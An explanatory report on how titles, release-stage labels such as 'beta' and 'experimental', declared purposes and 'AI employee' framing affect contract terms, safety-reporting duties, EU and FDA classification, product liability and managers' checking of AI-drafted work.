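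People sometimes also trust AI products that don't have a professional title. If the pastor's account is accurate, he relied on a general chatbot for a serious medical decision. In Vicente and Matute's experiments, people followed wrong advice from a system called just an "AI", even after noticing that it made errors. Removing professional titles would probably reduce overreliance less than supporters of the change hope.

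A title also affects who finds a chatbot. The Pennsylvania investigator found "Emilie" by searching for "psychiatry", as someone who wanted treatment might. Without the professional terms in its name and description, the character would be harder for that person to find, even if the model were the same. Its creator could still describe it as "a good listener who knows about depression", which is less likely to imply a licence.

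Title rules may have an advantage in not restricting the advice itself. Illinois's restrictions apply however well an AI therapist performs, which hurts people who cannot find or afford a human one. Under a title rule, those people can still use the chatbot, but the company cannot falsely suggest that a licensed professional provides or oversees its advice. AB 489 restricts what a company may call its product but lets it offer the same advice under another name, even though the bill's sponsors, the California Medical Association and the union SEIU California, have members with an economic interest in keeping AI out of their professions.

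## What "beta", "preview" and "experimental" change

Companies use professional titles to raise users' expectations and release-stage labels to lower them. Release-stage labels can also put customers on weaker contract terms and give the company a reason to postpone safety duties that begin at "release". The last two effects don't depend on whether users notice the label.

### What users make of the word

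In a 2016 plan for Tesla, Elon Musk wrote that the company called Autopilot "beta" to reduce complacency and to show that the system would keep improving. He said Tesla would drop the word once Autopilot was about ten times safer than the average American vehicle.

The aim was sensible, but there is little direct evidence that the word "beta" achieves it. The nearest comparison is the general notices on chatbots, which have had mixed results. "Beta" gives users even less to act on, since it includes no instruction to check anything.

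Companies also tend to promote unfinished products as their best. In *Gemini 2.5*, Kavukcuoglu (2025) announced Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental under the heading "Our most intelligent AI model" and wrote that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". A reader could take "experimental" to mean unreliable, or just new. In *Gemini 2.5 is the New SoTA*, the blogger thezvi noted the label but called the launch "a rather widespread release".

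A label that stays on a product for years probably loses whatever effect it had. Google kept "beta" on Gmail from 2004 to 2009, by which time tens of millions of people relied on it. Google dropped the word partly because large companies did not want to run their business on software that sounded like a trial.

### Weaker contract terms

Google Cloud, which sells computing and AI models to businesses, applies special terms to anything it labels "Early Access", "Alpha", "Beta", "Preview", "Experimental" or something similar. Google therefore chooses the terms when it chooses the label. Microsoft has separate terms for previews on Azure, its cloud platform, and Law Insider reproduces the general preview clause from Microsoft's cloud agreement.

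| | Google preview | Google finished product | Microsoft preview | Microsoft finished product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty | None | One year for "premium software" | None | Limited warranties |
| Guaranteed service level | None | Yes, where Google offers one | None | Yes, for many services |
| Technical support | Normally none | Available, sometimes for a fee | Not assured | Normally available |
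| Limit on what the company pays | The contract's ordinary limit or $25,000, whichever is lower | The contract's ordinary limit | Depends on the customer's contract | Depends on the customer's contract |
| Permitted use of generative AI | Testing only, with many exceptions | Business use | Not intended for live use, and early-access previews may not be used live | Business use |
| Copyright claims | No protection from Google | Google covers some claims | No protection for early-access previews | Microsoft defends the customer, on conditions |

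Google's $25,000 limit is strict for a large customer. For services that Google runs on another company's cloud, the same document sets the limit at $25,000 or the customer's fees for the past 12 months, whichever is higher. Suppose a customer has paid $1 million in fees in that period and loses $400,000 through a fault for which Google is liable. It could recover the full $400,000 under the second formula, but at most $25,000 under the preview terms.

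The main contract's exceptions, such as those for fraud and for deaths or injuries caused by negligence, still apply to the preview limit, so the limit mostly affects business losses. It also can't bind outsiders, but Google Cloud's agreement for test products makes the customer responsible for protecting itself "and others" from the risks of using them.

Even for its finished online services, Microsoft makes the customer bear the risk of faults that could kill or injure someone, and cover Microsoft's losses from any claims. The preview label therefore makes more difference to a customer who loses money than to one whose product hurts somebody.

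Weaker protection is fair if the customer is only testing, because little can go wrong in a test. Google Cloud says previews are normally intended for test environments only. The November 2025 version of its *ADDITIONAL TERMS FOR GENERATIVE AI PREVIEW PRODUCTS* barred customers from using generative AI previews commercially or showing the output to third parties, unless the company had given written permission.

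Google Cloud's current terms keep that ban but exempt a long list of products on its agent platform, including Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and a general category of paid previews. The exemption lifts only the restrictions on use, so the $25,000 limit and the lack of a warranty still apply. A company can therefore pay for a preview model and run its customer service on it with no more protection than if it were testing the model.

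Google can answer that its customers are businesses, which can read a contract and choose an older, finished model. That is reasonable for a bank with a legal department, but less so for a small firm that picks the newest model available.

### The missing Gemini 2.5 Pro model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on March 25, 2025, without a model card, the document in which a developer usually reports a model's safety tests and limitations. The company had already made several promises about such reporting (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). At the White House in July 2023, it agreed to publish reports, including safety evaluations, on major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it promised to disclose its models' capabilities and risk assessments, and to explain the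 role of governments and other outsiders in assessing those risks.

Within days of the launch, Google gave the model to all of its free users, hundreds of millions of people, and posted that it wanted to get it "into more people's hands asap". On April 3 Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that there was no safety report because the release was "experimental". According to TIME, she said that Google had already run safety tests. She explained that Google uses experimental releases to offer a model in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it before the production launch, when it would publish the model card. But this release does not seem limited, since all of Google's free users could use the model.

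Google soon began selling the model too. Google's *Start building with Gemini 2.5 Pro* announced a paid "public preview" for developers, with higher usage limits than the free experimental version. Twenty-two days after the launch, on April 16, Google published a short model card. The *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) promised a detailed technical report after the 2.5 series became generally available.

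Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". He suggested that Google either had not finished its safety tests or had a new policy of withholding the results until full release (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). Google said it was "inaccurate" to suggest that it had gone back on its commitments.

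On April 28, more than a month after the launch, Google added a 17-page document with results from specific tests. Google had found "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. A longer report followed in June, when the public had been using the model for almost three months.

The British government was cautious in public. The minister Feryal Clark said in a written answer in July, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), that the government expected everyone who had signed the Seoul commitments "to stand by their agreements".

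On August 29, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini, of "a troubling breach of trust". In PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which a campaign group organised and three more parliamentarians later signed, they argued that calling a publicly accessible model "experimental" "does not absolve Google of its safety obligations". They asked the company to do three things:

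- count a model as deployed once the public can use it
- publish a timetable for the safety reports on all future models
- state which government agencies and independent testers are involved in testing each model, and when

Google replied that it was keeping its promises and that its models went through "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI", the British government's AI Security Institute (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). But Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute only after the launch, so the institute's tests could not have influenced the decision to release it.

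The parliamentarians were right that the model had been deployed, in any ordinary sense of the word. It is less clear whether Google broke its promises. In the passages they quote from the Seoul commitments, Google agreed to test models before deployment, with independent evaluators "as appropriate", but set no deadline for publishing the results. If Google ran its own tests before launch, it may have kept the promise to test. But people used the model for a month before they could read the results, so the promise of transparency did little for them.

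Companies could give other excuses for a late safety report besides calling a model "experimental". OpenAI published the safety report for Deep Research, its tool for long research tasks, 22 days after launch. It published none for GPT-4.1, arguing that this was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models scored higher on many benchmarks. It also promoted GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, for which it had published a safety evaluation.

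A preview label doesn't have to delay a safety report. Google Cloud's terms class Gemini 3 Pro as a preview, but Willison lists a model card among the documents Google published on the day it launched the model in November 2025. One launch doesn't prove that every preview now comes with a card, but it makes the excuse Google gave in April 2025 harder to use again.

### When the duty begins

Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has required developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model. In that report, the largest developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. A report published 22 days late would violate this rule, whatever the company called the release.

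Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. The law makes an exception for access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model. Doshi stressed feedback and improvement, which sounds a little like a claim to that exception. The claim would be plausible for 500 invited testers, but much weaker for a release to hundreds of millions of people by a company that wanted more people to have the model as soon as possible.

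SB 53 also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a small sum for Google.

The European Union's AI Act also applies regardless of the label. Under Article 3, a company places a model or system on the market when it first supplies the product for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, "whether in return for payment or free ...". A free experimental chatbot can meet that definition. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before that point, but the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so a company can't avoid the Act by calling a public release a test.

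The Act would not have required Google to publish a model card in March 2025, because its duties for general-purpose models did not begin until that August. Those duties also mostly involve giving information to regulators and to companies that build on the model, so a European user might still have no safety report to read on launch day.

AI companies' own safety policies can depend on the release stage more than these laws do. Google DeepMind's February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework required an internal committee to approve the safety case for a model with dangerous capabilities before "general availability". An experimental release comes before general availability, so the requirement did not cover the stage at which Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the public. The September 2025 revision described these reviews as coming before external launches and extended them to large-scale internal use.

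OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 bases the duty to have safeguards on what a model can do. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before deployment if it rates a dangerous capability "High", and during development if it rates the capability "Critical". The second rule is harder to avoid with a label, because it applies before there is a release to label. It still depends on OpenAI rating its own model correctly.

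### The recall of "Full Self-Driving Beta"

Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, who signed the letter, asked TIME's readers to imagine a carmaker that invited the public to experiment with a vehicle and give feedback when they crashed. Tesla had already done something fairly close. It released "Full Self-Driving Beta" to a small group of owners in October 2020, and by February 2023 the software was installed, or about to be installed, on 362,758 cars in the United States.

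That month Tesla recalled all of them at the request of NHTSA, the federal car-safety regulator. The agency had found that the software could drive straight on from a turn-only lane, pass a stop sign without fully stopping and enter a junction on a yellow light without due caution. It could also respond too little to changes in the speed limit. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but agreed to the recall "out of an abundance of caution". The company knew of 18 warranty claims that might be related, and of no injuries or deaths.

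American law requires a manufacturer to fix a safety defect in a vehicle or its equipment, with no exception for trial software, so NHTSA did not have to decide whether the product was finished. The lack of an exception makes sense because a car on a public road can hit people who never joined the trial.

The remedy was a free over-the-air software update, and Musk objected to calling it a "recall" because no car had to return to a workshop. Tesla kept the "beta" label after the recall and replaced it with "(Supervised)" in 2024, which means it no longer has to explain when the product will be finished.

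### Telling a trial from a sale

An honest release-stage label is useful. Google Cloud's *And then there were two* (2020) argued that customers can learn about a product's readiness, support, polish and price from its launch stage. Microsoft gives a more specific warning that preview models on Azure may carry higher risks of harmful output and be easier to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safety rules). Customers can use that warning when choosing between a preview and a finished model.

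Public trials also reveal faults that a company's staff miss, because outside users use products in ways that nobody planned. If regulators treated every small trial as a full release, companies might test on fewer people and discover problems later. Some might drop the label and sell the same unfinished product as finished.

But the benefit of adding testers runs out long before the harm does. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 10,000. A trial with 10,000 conversations has about a 63% chance of producing at least one example, and a trial with 50,000 has a more than 99% chance. A release that leads to 100 million conversations would produce about 10,000 examples, and the developer would learn nothing new from almost all of them. Finding very rare faults takes larger trials, but a company can expand a trial in steps and stop when it finds something serious.

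Article 60 of the AI Act describes a genuine trial fairly well. It lets companies test certain high-risk systems, defined mainly by their intended purpose, on real people before putting them on the market. The company needs an approved plan and, in most cases, the participants' informed consent. It must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The test can last up to six months and be extended once, by up to six more.

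Four questions, partly based on those conditions, help to separate a trial from a sale:

| Question | A real trial | Gemini 2.5 Pro, spring 2025 | Full Self-Driving Beta, early 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many people use it? | As many as the test needs | All free users, hundreds of millions | Drivers of up to 362,758 cars |
| What do they pay? | Nothing, or a reduced price | Nothing, or a fee for the developers' preview | Up to $15,000, or a monthly subscription |
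| How long does it last? | Until a date set in advance | About three months | More than two years, and another year after the recall |
| What would end it? | A published standard | A production launch after feedback and improvements | No fixed date, despite Musk's earlier standard for Autopilot |

Neither product looks much like a trial. Google's release was short but had far too many users. Tesla had fewer users, but it charged them a high price and kept the release going for years. Both companies could credibly say they were collecting feedback, but they were also distributing a product to anyone who wanted it or would pay for it.

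Price is the weakest of the four signs. Running a large model is expensive, so a cloud company may charge testers to cover its costs, and a free release to millions of people can be more dangerous than a paid one to a hundred. The number of users matters most for safety duties, because it largely determines how many people a fault can reach. The permitted use matters more for contract terms. A company that lets customers run their business on a preview, and charges them for it, has little justification for keeping a liability limit meant for testing. The justification is even weaker for AI agents sold as previews, because an agent can delete a customer's files as well as give a wrong answer.

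The end of the trial is the easiest part to leave vague. Google Cloud says its previews last about six months on average, and Google says experimental releases on its Maps platform typically last up to 12 months, but neither figure is a deadline. Musk set a clearer end point when he promised to drop "beta" once Autopilot was ten times safer than the average vehicle. Outsiders could have checked this, provided Tesla published crash figures comparing similar cars on similar roads.

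## How a declared purpose decides which rules apply

A product's intended purpose is the use its maker declares in labels, instructions and marketing. It often decides whether the maker has certain duties at all, while a label such as "preview" can affect when those duties begin. The same language model can be a lightly regulated writing aid or a heavily regulated recruitment tool, depending partly on what its maker says it is for. Regulators in Europe and the United States can disregard the declared purpose if the rest of the product contradicts it, and European liability law gives it even less weight once someone is hurt.

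### "Not for hiring decisions"

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, including risk management, technical documentation and human oversight. An AI system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an independent assessment. It can also be high-risk because it has one of the uses listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online overview of the law, gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as a high-risk example.

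Both routes depend on the system's intended purpose, which Article 3(12) defines as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, advertisements and other sales materials, public statements and technical documentation. The provider is usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. Providers classify their own systems, and national authorities supervise them.

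Suppose a company sells a general chatbot and an employer uses it to rank 200 job applicants. The company would like to avoid the high-risk duties by writing "not for hiring decisions" in its terms of service. Whether this works depends on everything else the company publishes, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026):

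| What the maker publishes | Likely status | Who has the provider's duties |
|---|---|---|
| "Works for any business task", with no exclusions | High-risk | The maker |
| "Not for hiring decisions" in the terms, but a sales video that shows CV ranking | High-risk | The maker |
| The same exclusion in the terms, manual and marketing, with no hiring examples | Not high-risk as sold | The employer, if it changes the purpose |

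The second case is easy to justify, because otherwise a company could advertise a use to customers and deny it to regulators. The case is also common. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, points out that many makers of general-purpose AI mention human resources and recruitment in their marketing, and thinks that excluding those uses in the terms of service may not protect them.

The first case is more debatable, because the maker has never mentioned hiring. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* sets out an earlier argument that failing to prevent a use is different from intending it, so most of the duties should pass to the customer. Article 3(12) gives this argument some support, since a maker that says nothing about hiring has not obviously "specified" it. But a maker that attracts customers by saying its product works for any task has arguably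 specified all of them. The Commission's position is weaker against a maker that says little.

The Commission also distinguishes the intended purpose from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which lies outside it. The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains in *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) that a maker does not intend a misuse just because it could predict it. A consistent exclusion is therefore very valuable to the maker. An employer who uses the chatbot for hiring is misusing it if the maker rules out that use everywhere, but the same predictable use is part of the chatbot's purpose if the maker presents it as suitable for everything.

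Promising human supervision does not take an AI system out of the high-risk class. A company might call its product an "assistant" and stress that a recruiter makes the final decision, but the system's purpose stays the same. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High-Risk AI Systems* reports that the Commission treats human oversight as a duty for high-risk systems, not as grounds for exempting them.

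The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission took comments until July 23, 2026, and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026) in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

### When the customer becomes the provider

Under Article 25 of the Act, another company can take on the provider's duties by putting its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025), a non-profit's guide to the law, includes questions for companies about the same three changes.

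An employer that sets up the general chatbot to rank applicants, against the maker's clear instructions, could therefore become the system's legal provider. The employer would have to manage the risks, document the system and show that it met the Act's requirements, even if the employer had not changed any code. The original maker would no longer be the provider of that system.

Article 25 normally requires the original maker to give the new provider information and technical access. But if the maker has clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system, it does not have to hand over the documentation. The exclusion can free the maker from both the high-risk duties and the duty to help the new provider meet them.

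If 20 employers each spent €50,000 assessing the same chatbot for hiring, they would spend €1 million in total, much of it on testing that the maker could have done once, more cheaply and with better access to the model. But shifting all the duties to the maker would also be wrong, because the employers are better placed to judge whether the applicants resemble the people in the test data and whether recruiters ever overrule the chatbot's ranking.

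It isn't clear how much an employer must do to "modify" a purpose. Building a recruitment system on top of the chatbot fairly clearly counts, but it is less clear whether a manager modifies the purpose by pasting three CVs into the chatbot against company policy. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that may settle such cases.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. A package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the duties for Annex III uses from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2, 2027, to August 2, 2028. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the amendments took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the first original deadline. National Law Review lists hiring, education and credit assessment among the Annex III uses, and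 medical devices and machinery among the regulated products.

The delay is partly due to missing technical standards, which companies could follow to be presumed compliant. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, mentions only one published standard for high-risk AI, on quality management. The Act also exempts most systems already on the market by a cut-off date unless their design later changes significantly, so some products may stay outside the high-risk rules for longer.

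### Wellness products and medical devices

American medical regulation has worked this way for much longer. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a product as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, or for affecting the body's structure or functions. A maker that wants to avoid these rules can say its product is for "general wellness" instead.

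Under FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), guidance issued on January 6, a wellness product must present a low risk and have only wellness uses, such as fitness, relaxation or better sleep. Its maker may mention certain diseases, but only to say that a healthy lifestyle may reduce their risk or help people live well with them. An app that records sleep, work and exercise, which "may help living well with anxiety", qualifies, but an app whose maker says that it helps treat an anxiety disorder does not. Two makers could therefore sell nearly identical software and be treated differently because of what they say it does.

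Besides the declared purpose, the FDA considers a product's advertising, its user interface and what it does. A product loses its wellness status if, for example, it prompts the user to take specific clinical action, guides treatment or claims medical-grade accuracy. A notification may suggest that the user see a professional, but it may not name a disease or call a reading abnormal.

The same list rules out references to specific diseases, which seems to conflict with the anxiety app. The list follows a discussion of body sensors, so the FDA may have meant it mainly for sensors.

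Three of the FDA's examples show how far a disclaimer can go:

- A wearable for elite athletes measures haemoglobin and other values through the skin. Its maker labels it for exercise only and disclaims any use in diagnosis. It counts as a wellness product if the values are validated.
- A wrist device estimates blood pressure as part of tracking activity and recovery. It also passes with validated values, but would fail if any claim implied a medical use.
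- A glucose monitor with tiny needles carries an explicit instruction that people with diabetes should not use it. The FDA accepts the wellness claim but not the product, because the needles pierce the skin and the monitor is therefore not low risk.

A disclaimer can change the legal purpose of a measurement, but not how invasive it is. The FDA's test for low risk works well for needles, implants and lasers, but it is harder to apply to a chatbot, whose main danger is that someone will believe a wrong answer. Qualifying as a wellness product does not mean the FDA has found the product safe or effective.

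The maker controls everything on the FDA's list. If half the buyers of a sleep tracker use it to watch for a breathing disorder that its maker never mentions, their use alone does not make it a medical device, but it would become one if the maker responded by adding an alarm for the disorder. The EU's treatment of foreseeable misuse has a similar limit.

### Software that advises doctors

Congress has exempted software that helps health professionals make decisions if it meets four conditions. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from ordinary medical information, and must support a professional rather than a patient. It must also let the professional review the basis for its advice, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

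A label that reads "the doctor makes the final decision" does not meet the last condition by itself. The FDA recommends that the maker explain in plain language how it developed and tested the software, what data it used and what is missing from the patient's record. In one example, software uses a database of clinical studies to rank depression treatments for a doctor. The FDA counts it as a device because the doctor cannot see the full studies and does not learn which ones best match the patient.

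The FDA also considers how urgent a decision is. If it is urgent, the agency assumes that the professional probably won't have time to check the software's advice. It does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from information such as weight, smoking and blood pressure, but it does intend to oversee the same software if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours. Drivers who supervise a car can also have too little time to check what it is doing.

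FDA Commissioner Marty Makary presented the revised guidance as an effort to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The law firm Covington found in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the guidance kept many existing policies and was not a fundamental deregulatory shift. Software that gives medical recommendations to patients or their caregivers still meets the definition of a device, although under older policies the FDA leaves some low-risk products alone.

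### Where the maker's words stop working

The classification rules apply before anyone is hurt. Injuries fall under a new EU law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive. It covers products placed on the market from December 9, 2026, while the 1985 directive still covers earlier ones. The original text covered products sold "after 9 December", leaving a one-day gap between the two laws that a correction closed in May 2026.

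The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by their defective products, even if the manufacturers were not careless. Software counts as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. A company that puts its own name on someone else's product also counts as the manufacturer, much as under Article 25 of the AI Act.

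A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect or the law requires. Under Article 7, a court must consider how the maker presented and labelled the product. A product name that implies a capability, or an advertisement, can therefore raise the level of safety the maker must deliver, and a clear limit on use can lower it. But the court must also consider the product's design, its reasonably foreseeable use and the needs of its intended users.

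The recitals, or introductory paragraphs, of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) explain how to weigh these factors. The test is what the public at large can expect, not what one well-informed buyer expected. Warnings "cannot be considered sufficient to make an otherwise defective product safe", and a maker cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse in concentration or the predictable behaviour of children.

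Liability law differs from the AI Act mainly in how it treats misuse. Under the Act, an employer's predictable misuse of a chatbot does not by itself make the chatbot high-risk, but in a liability case, predictable misuse is part of the standard the product has to meet. However, these recitals guide judges and are not rules in themselves, and courts have not yet applied them to AI.

Article 15 prevents a maker from limiting or excluding this liability by contract, so a disclaimer of all warranties, like the one in Microsoft's Copilot terms, could not block an injured person's claim under the directive.

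Under Article 13, a court may reduce the compensation if the injured person was at fault, so a warning can still help the maker as evidence that a careless user knew the risk. But the court cannot reduce it because a third party was at fault. In the Miami case, the driver's fault cut Tesla's share of the victims' losses to a third. If a European court had found the car defective under the new directive and valued the losses the same, Tesla would have owed the victims the full $129 million, though it might then have tried to recover part of that from the driver. A supervision qualifier therefore protects a European carmaker much less when the victim is a pedestrian.

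The directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and the loss of personal data files. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so if a chatbot unfairly rejected an applicant, the applicant would need to sue under another law.

### A chatbot "for information only"

Suppose a company sells a general chatbot with the label "for information only", and many people ask it about their symptoms. One user describes a sudden, severe headache and a stiff neck. The chatbot suggests that she has a tension headache and should rest. She waits a day, but she has meningitis and suffers lasting harm.

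| What the maker has done | EU AI Act | FDA rules | EU Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded medical use everywhere and promoted other uses | Probably not high-risk | Some argument that it is not a device | Liable if the chatbot is defective |
| Kept the label but advertised symptom checks | Label likely to fail | Label likely to fail | Liable if defective, and the advertisement raises expectations |
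| Kept the label and advertised nothing medical, but let the chatbot name diseases and recommend treatment | Uncertain | Wellness claim likely to fail | Liable if defective, and the design makes medical use foreseeable |

Under the AI Act, the chatbot would most likely become high-risk because it would count as a medical device that needs independent assessment. The duties for that class start in August 2028. The maker's position is weakest in the second row, because it has promoted the use that it disclaims. In the third row, the maker can say that users chose to ask medical questions. The Commission could answer that calling the answers information does not exclude medical use if the maker presents the chatbot as useful for everything.

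In the United States, the maker couldn't use the exemption for decision support, because the user is a patient. It would also have trouble calling the chatbot a wellness product, because "you probably have a tension headache" names a condition. Its best argument is that it never intended the chatbot for diagnosis, but that argument is weaker if it trained the chatbot to ask follow-up questions about symptoms and suggest likely causes.

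If the user sues in Europe, the label matters less, because asking a chatbot about a headache is lawful and easy to predict. The maker has a better defence in arguing that information harmed the user. Under recital 13, information is not a product, so the directive does not cover the contents of an e-book. The user could reply that an e-book contains fixed text, whereas the chatbot's software produced this answer in response to her symptoms, and that the same recital explicitly counts AI systems as products. Her reply seems stronger, but the point is unsettled and could decide the case.

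She would also have to show that the chatbot was defective, and one wrong answer may not be enough. Evidence that it often missed well-known signs of an emergency would help her. If technical complexity made a defect excessively difficult to prove, she would need to show only that one was likely, and the court would then presume it unless the maker rebutted the presumption. The court would also presume a defect if she showed that the maker had broken mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of injury. A maker that wrongly relied on its label to avoid the medical device rules could therefore be more likely to lose a liability case.

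If her losses were €400,000 and the court found her 25% at fault, perhaps because the chatbot had also told her to call a doctor, she would receive €300,000. A term limiting the maker's liability to €100 would not reduce that amount. If she had instead asked about her baby's fever and the baby had suffered the harm, she would count as a third party, so her carelessness would not reduce the award and the maker would owe the baby the full €400,000.

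## How "tool", "agent" and "employee" change who is blamed

Companies that sell AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions, often advertise them as colleagues. Microsoft has offered "autonomous agents" to "scale your team", and Amazon has promoted "intelligent teammates". In a 2025 study by MIT Sloan Management Review and the consulting firm BCG, 76% of executives saw agentic AI more as a coworker than as a tool, according to Fortune (2026).

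Calling software an employee might change how carefully people check its work and whom they blame when it fails, though the software still can't compensate anyone for its mistakes. The main experiment on this found no clear effect on managers overall. But among managers whose companies already list AI agents on their organisational charts, those who believed an "AI employee" had done the work checked it less well and put more of the responsibility on the AI.

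### The managers and ALEX-3

In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. Of these, 31% said their leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their company listed AI agents on organisational or workflow charts. The researchers found the managers through a network of professional experts, so the percentages may not hold for managers in general.

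An "AI employee" is often the same software as any other agent, with a formal role added. The imaginary one in the experiment, Heath Ledger, has a job title in a finance department and gets monthly performance reviews. It matches invoices to purchase orders and recommends whether to pay, but a human manager must approve each payment. So much of the manager's job is to catch the software's errors, and the experiment tested how well managers do this.

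About a week after the survey, 857 of the managers returned for the experiment, and 813 of them passed an attention check. They had 20 minutes to review five documents with planted errors. Human-resources managers reviewed job descriptions, and finance managers reviewed budgets. Managers in the same field saw the same documents, but the researchers randomly assigned each manager to be told that the drafts came from an AI tool the manager had used, an AI employee called ALEX-3, or a human employee called Alex.

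Across all 813 managers, the description had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. When asked to divide accountability for the documents, managers gave themselves 59% on average if a tool had written the drafts, 58% if ALEX-3 had, and 56% if Alex had.

The results differed for managers whose companies put AI agents on their charts. In the table, the figures for the AI employee are the averages for the AI tool plus the estimated effect of the new description.

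| Managers with AI agents on the company's charts | Told "AI tool" | Told "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score, from 0 to 1 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Asked for a further review when it could cost them | 50% | 72% |
| Accountability given to themselves | 51% | 42% |
| Accountability given to the AI system | 19% | 27% |
| Accountability given to their team | 21% | 24% |
| Accountability given to the company's leaders | 8% | 5% |

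The accuracy score, known as F1, equals 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of a manager's flags that marked real errors and *R* is the share of the planted errors that the manager caught. It falls if a manager misses errors or flags correct text. The score fell from 0.44 to 0.37, or about 16%, and the share of errors caught fell from 37% to 30%.

Almost every manager wanted a further review when it was free, so the researchers added a stake. Managers who asked for a review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more. Requests rose by 22 percentage points, or 44%, in this subgroup. Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, calls this "passing the buck".

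The draft's figures allow a kinder reading, because most of these managers had caught fewer than half of the errors. Asking for help was therefore usually the right choice under the task's rules. Among managers with AI agents on their charts, the "AI employee" description raised the share who chose correctly by about 17 percentage points. They may have sensed that they had checked badly, but wanting somebody else to do the work would have produced the same improvement.

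### Why the subgroup result needs caution

If 23% of the 813 managers had AI agents on their charts, the subgroup had about 187 people, or roughly 62 for each description. The accuracy result is based on fewer people, because 100 of the 813 managers had no accuracy score. The evidence is strongest for further reviews, where the gap between the two kinds of company is almost three times its standard error. The gap is just over twice its standard error for accuracy and less than twice for accountability, where it is significant only at the 10% level.

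Testing more subgroups also makes a false finding more likely. If researchers split their sample by ten irrelevant traits and test each at the usual 5% level, they have about a 40% chance of at least one false finding. The experiment's public registration, Bedard's *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (2026), lists the outcomes and the three traits used to balance the groups, but not whether company charts include AI agents. The detailed analysis plan is not public, so outsiders cannot check whether the researchers chose this split before they saw the data.

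Wiles and colleagues justify the split on the grounds that people can be expected to take the title "employee" seriously only where their company does. They also split the managers by daily AI use, by company size and by whether they worked in the technology industry, and none of these splits gave the same pattern. This makes a coincidence less likely but does not show that the chart itself caused the difference. Companies with AI agents on their charts differed in other ways too. The managers from them were less senior, and the researchers do not report a test for seniority.

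The descriptions differed in more than the title. The first group read "you used an AI tool" and that they had only recently started using it. The second group read that ALEX-3 had drafted the documents, had reported to them for six months and appeared on the department's chart. A manager might feel less responsible for ALEX-3's drafts because someone else seems to have written them, or might check them less because six months without a serious problem is reassuring. The human Alex had also reported to them for six months and was on the chart, but his drafts did not bring the same drop in accuracy. Those details alone therefore probably cannot explain the result, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of the word "employee" or the human-sounding name.

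### What the press reports left out

Several accounts of the experiment reported the subgroup result as a finding about managers in general. One was *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, a Harvard Business Review article by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues. According to BCG's summary of the article, which doesn't mention company charts, managers found 18% fewer errors when the researchers presented the AI as an employee. *AI agents are not your "coworkers"* (O'Donnell, 2026) repeats the 18% without limiting it to the subgroup. The figure probably refers to the drop in the share of errors caught, which was about 19% for the subgroup in the March draft.

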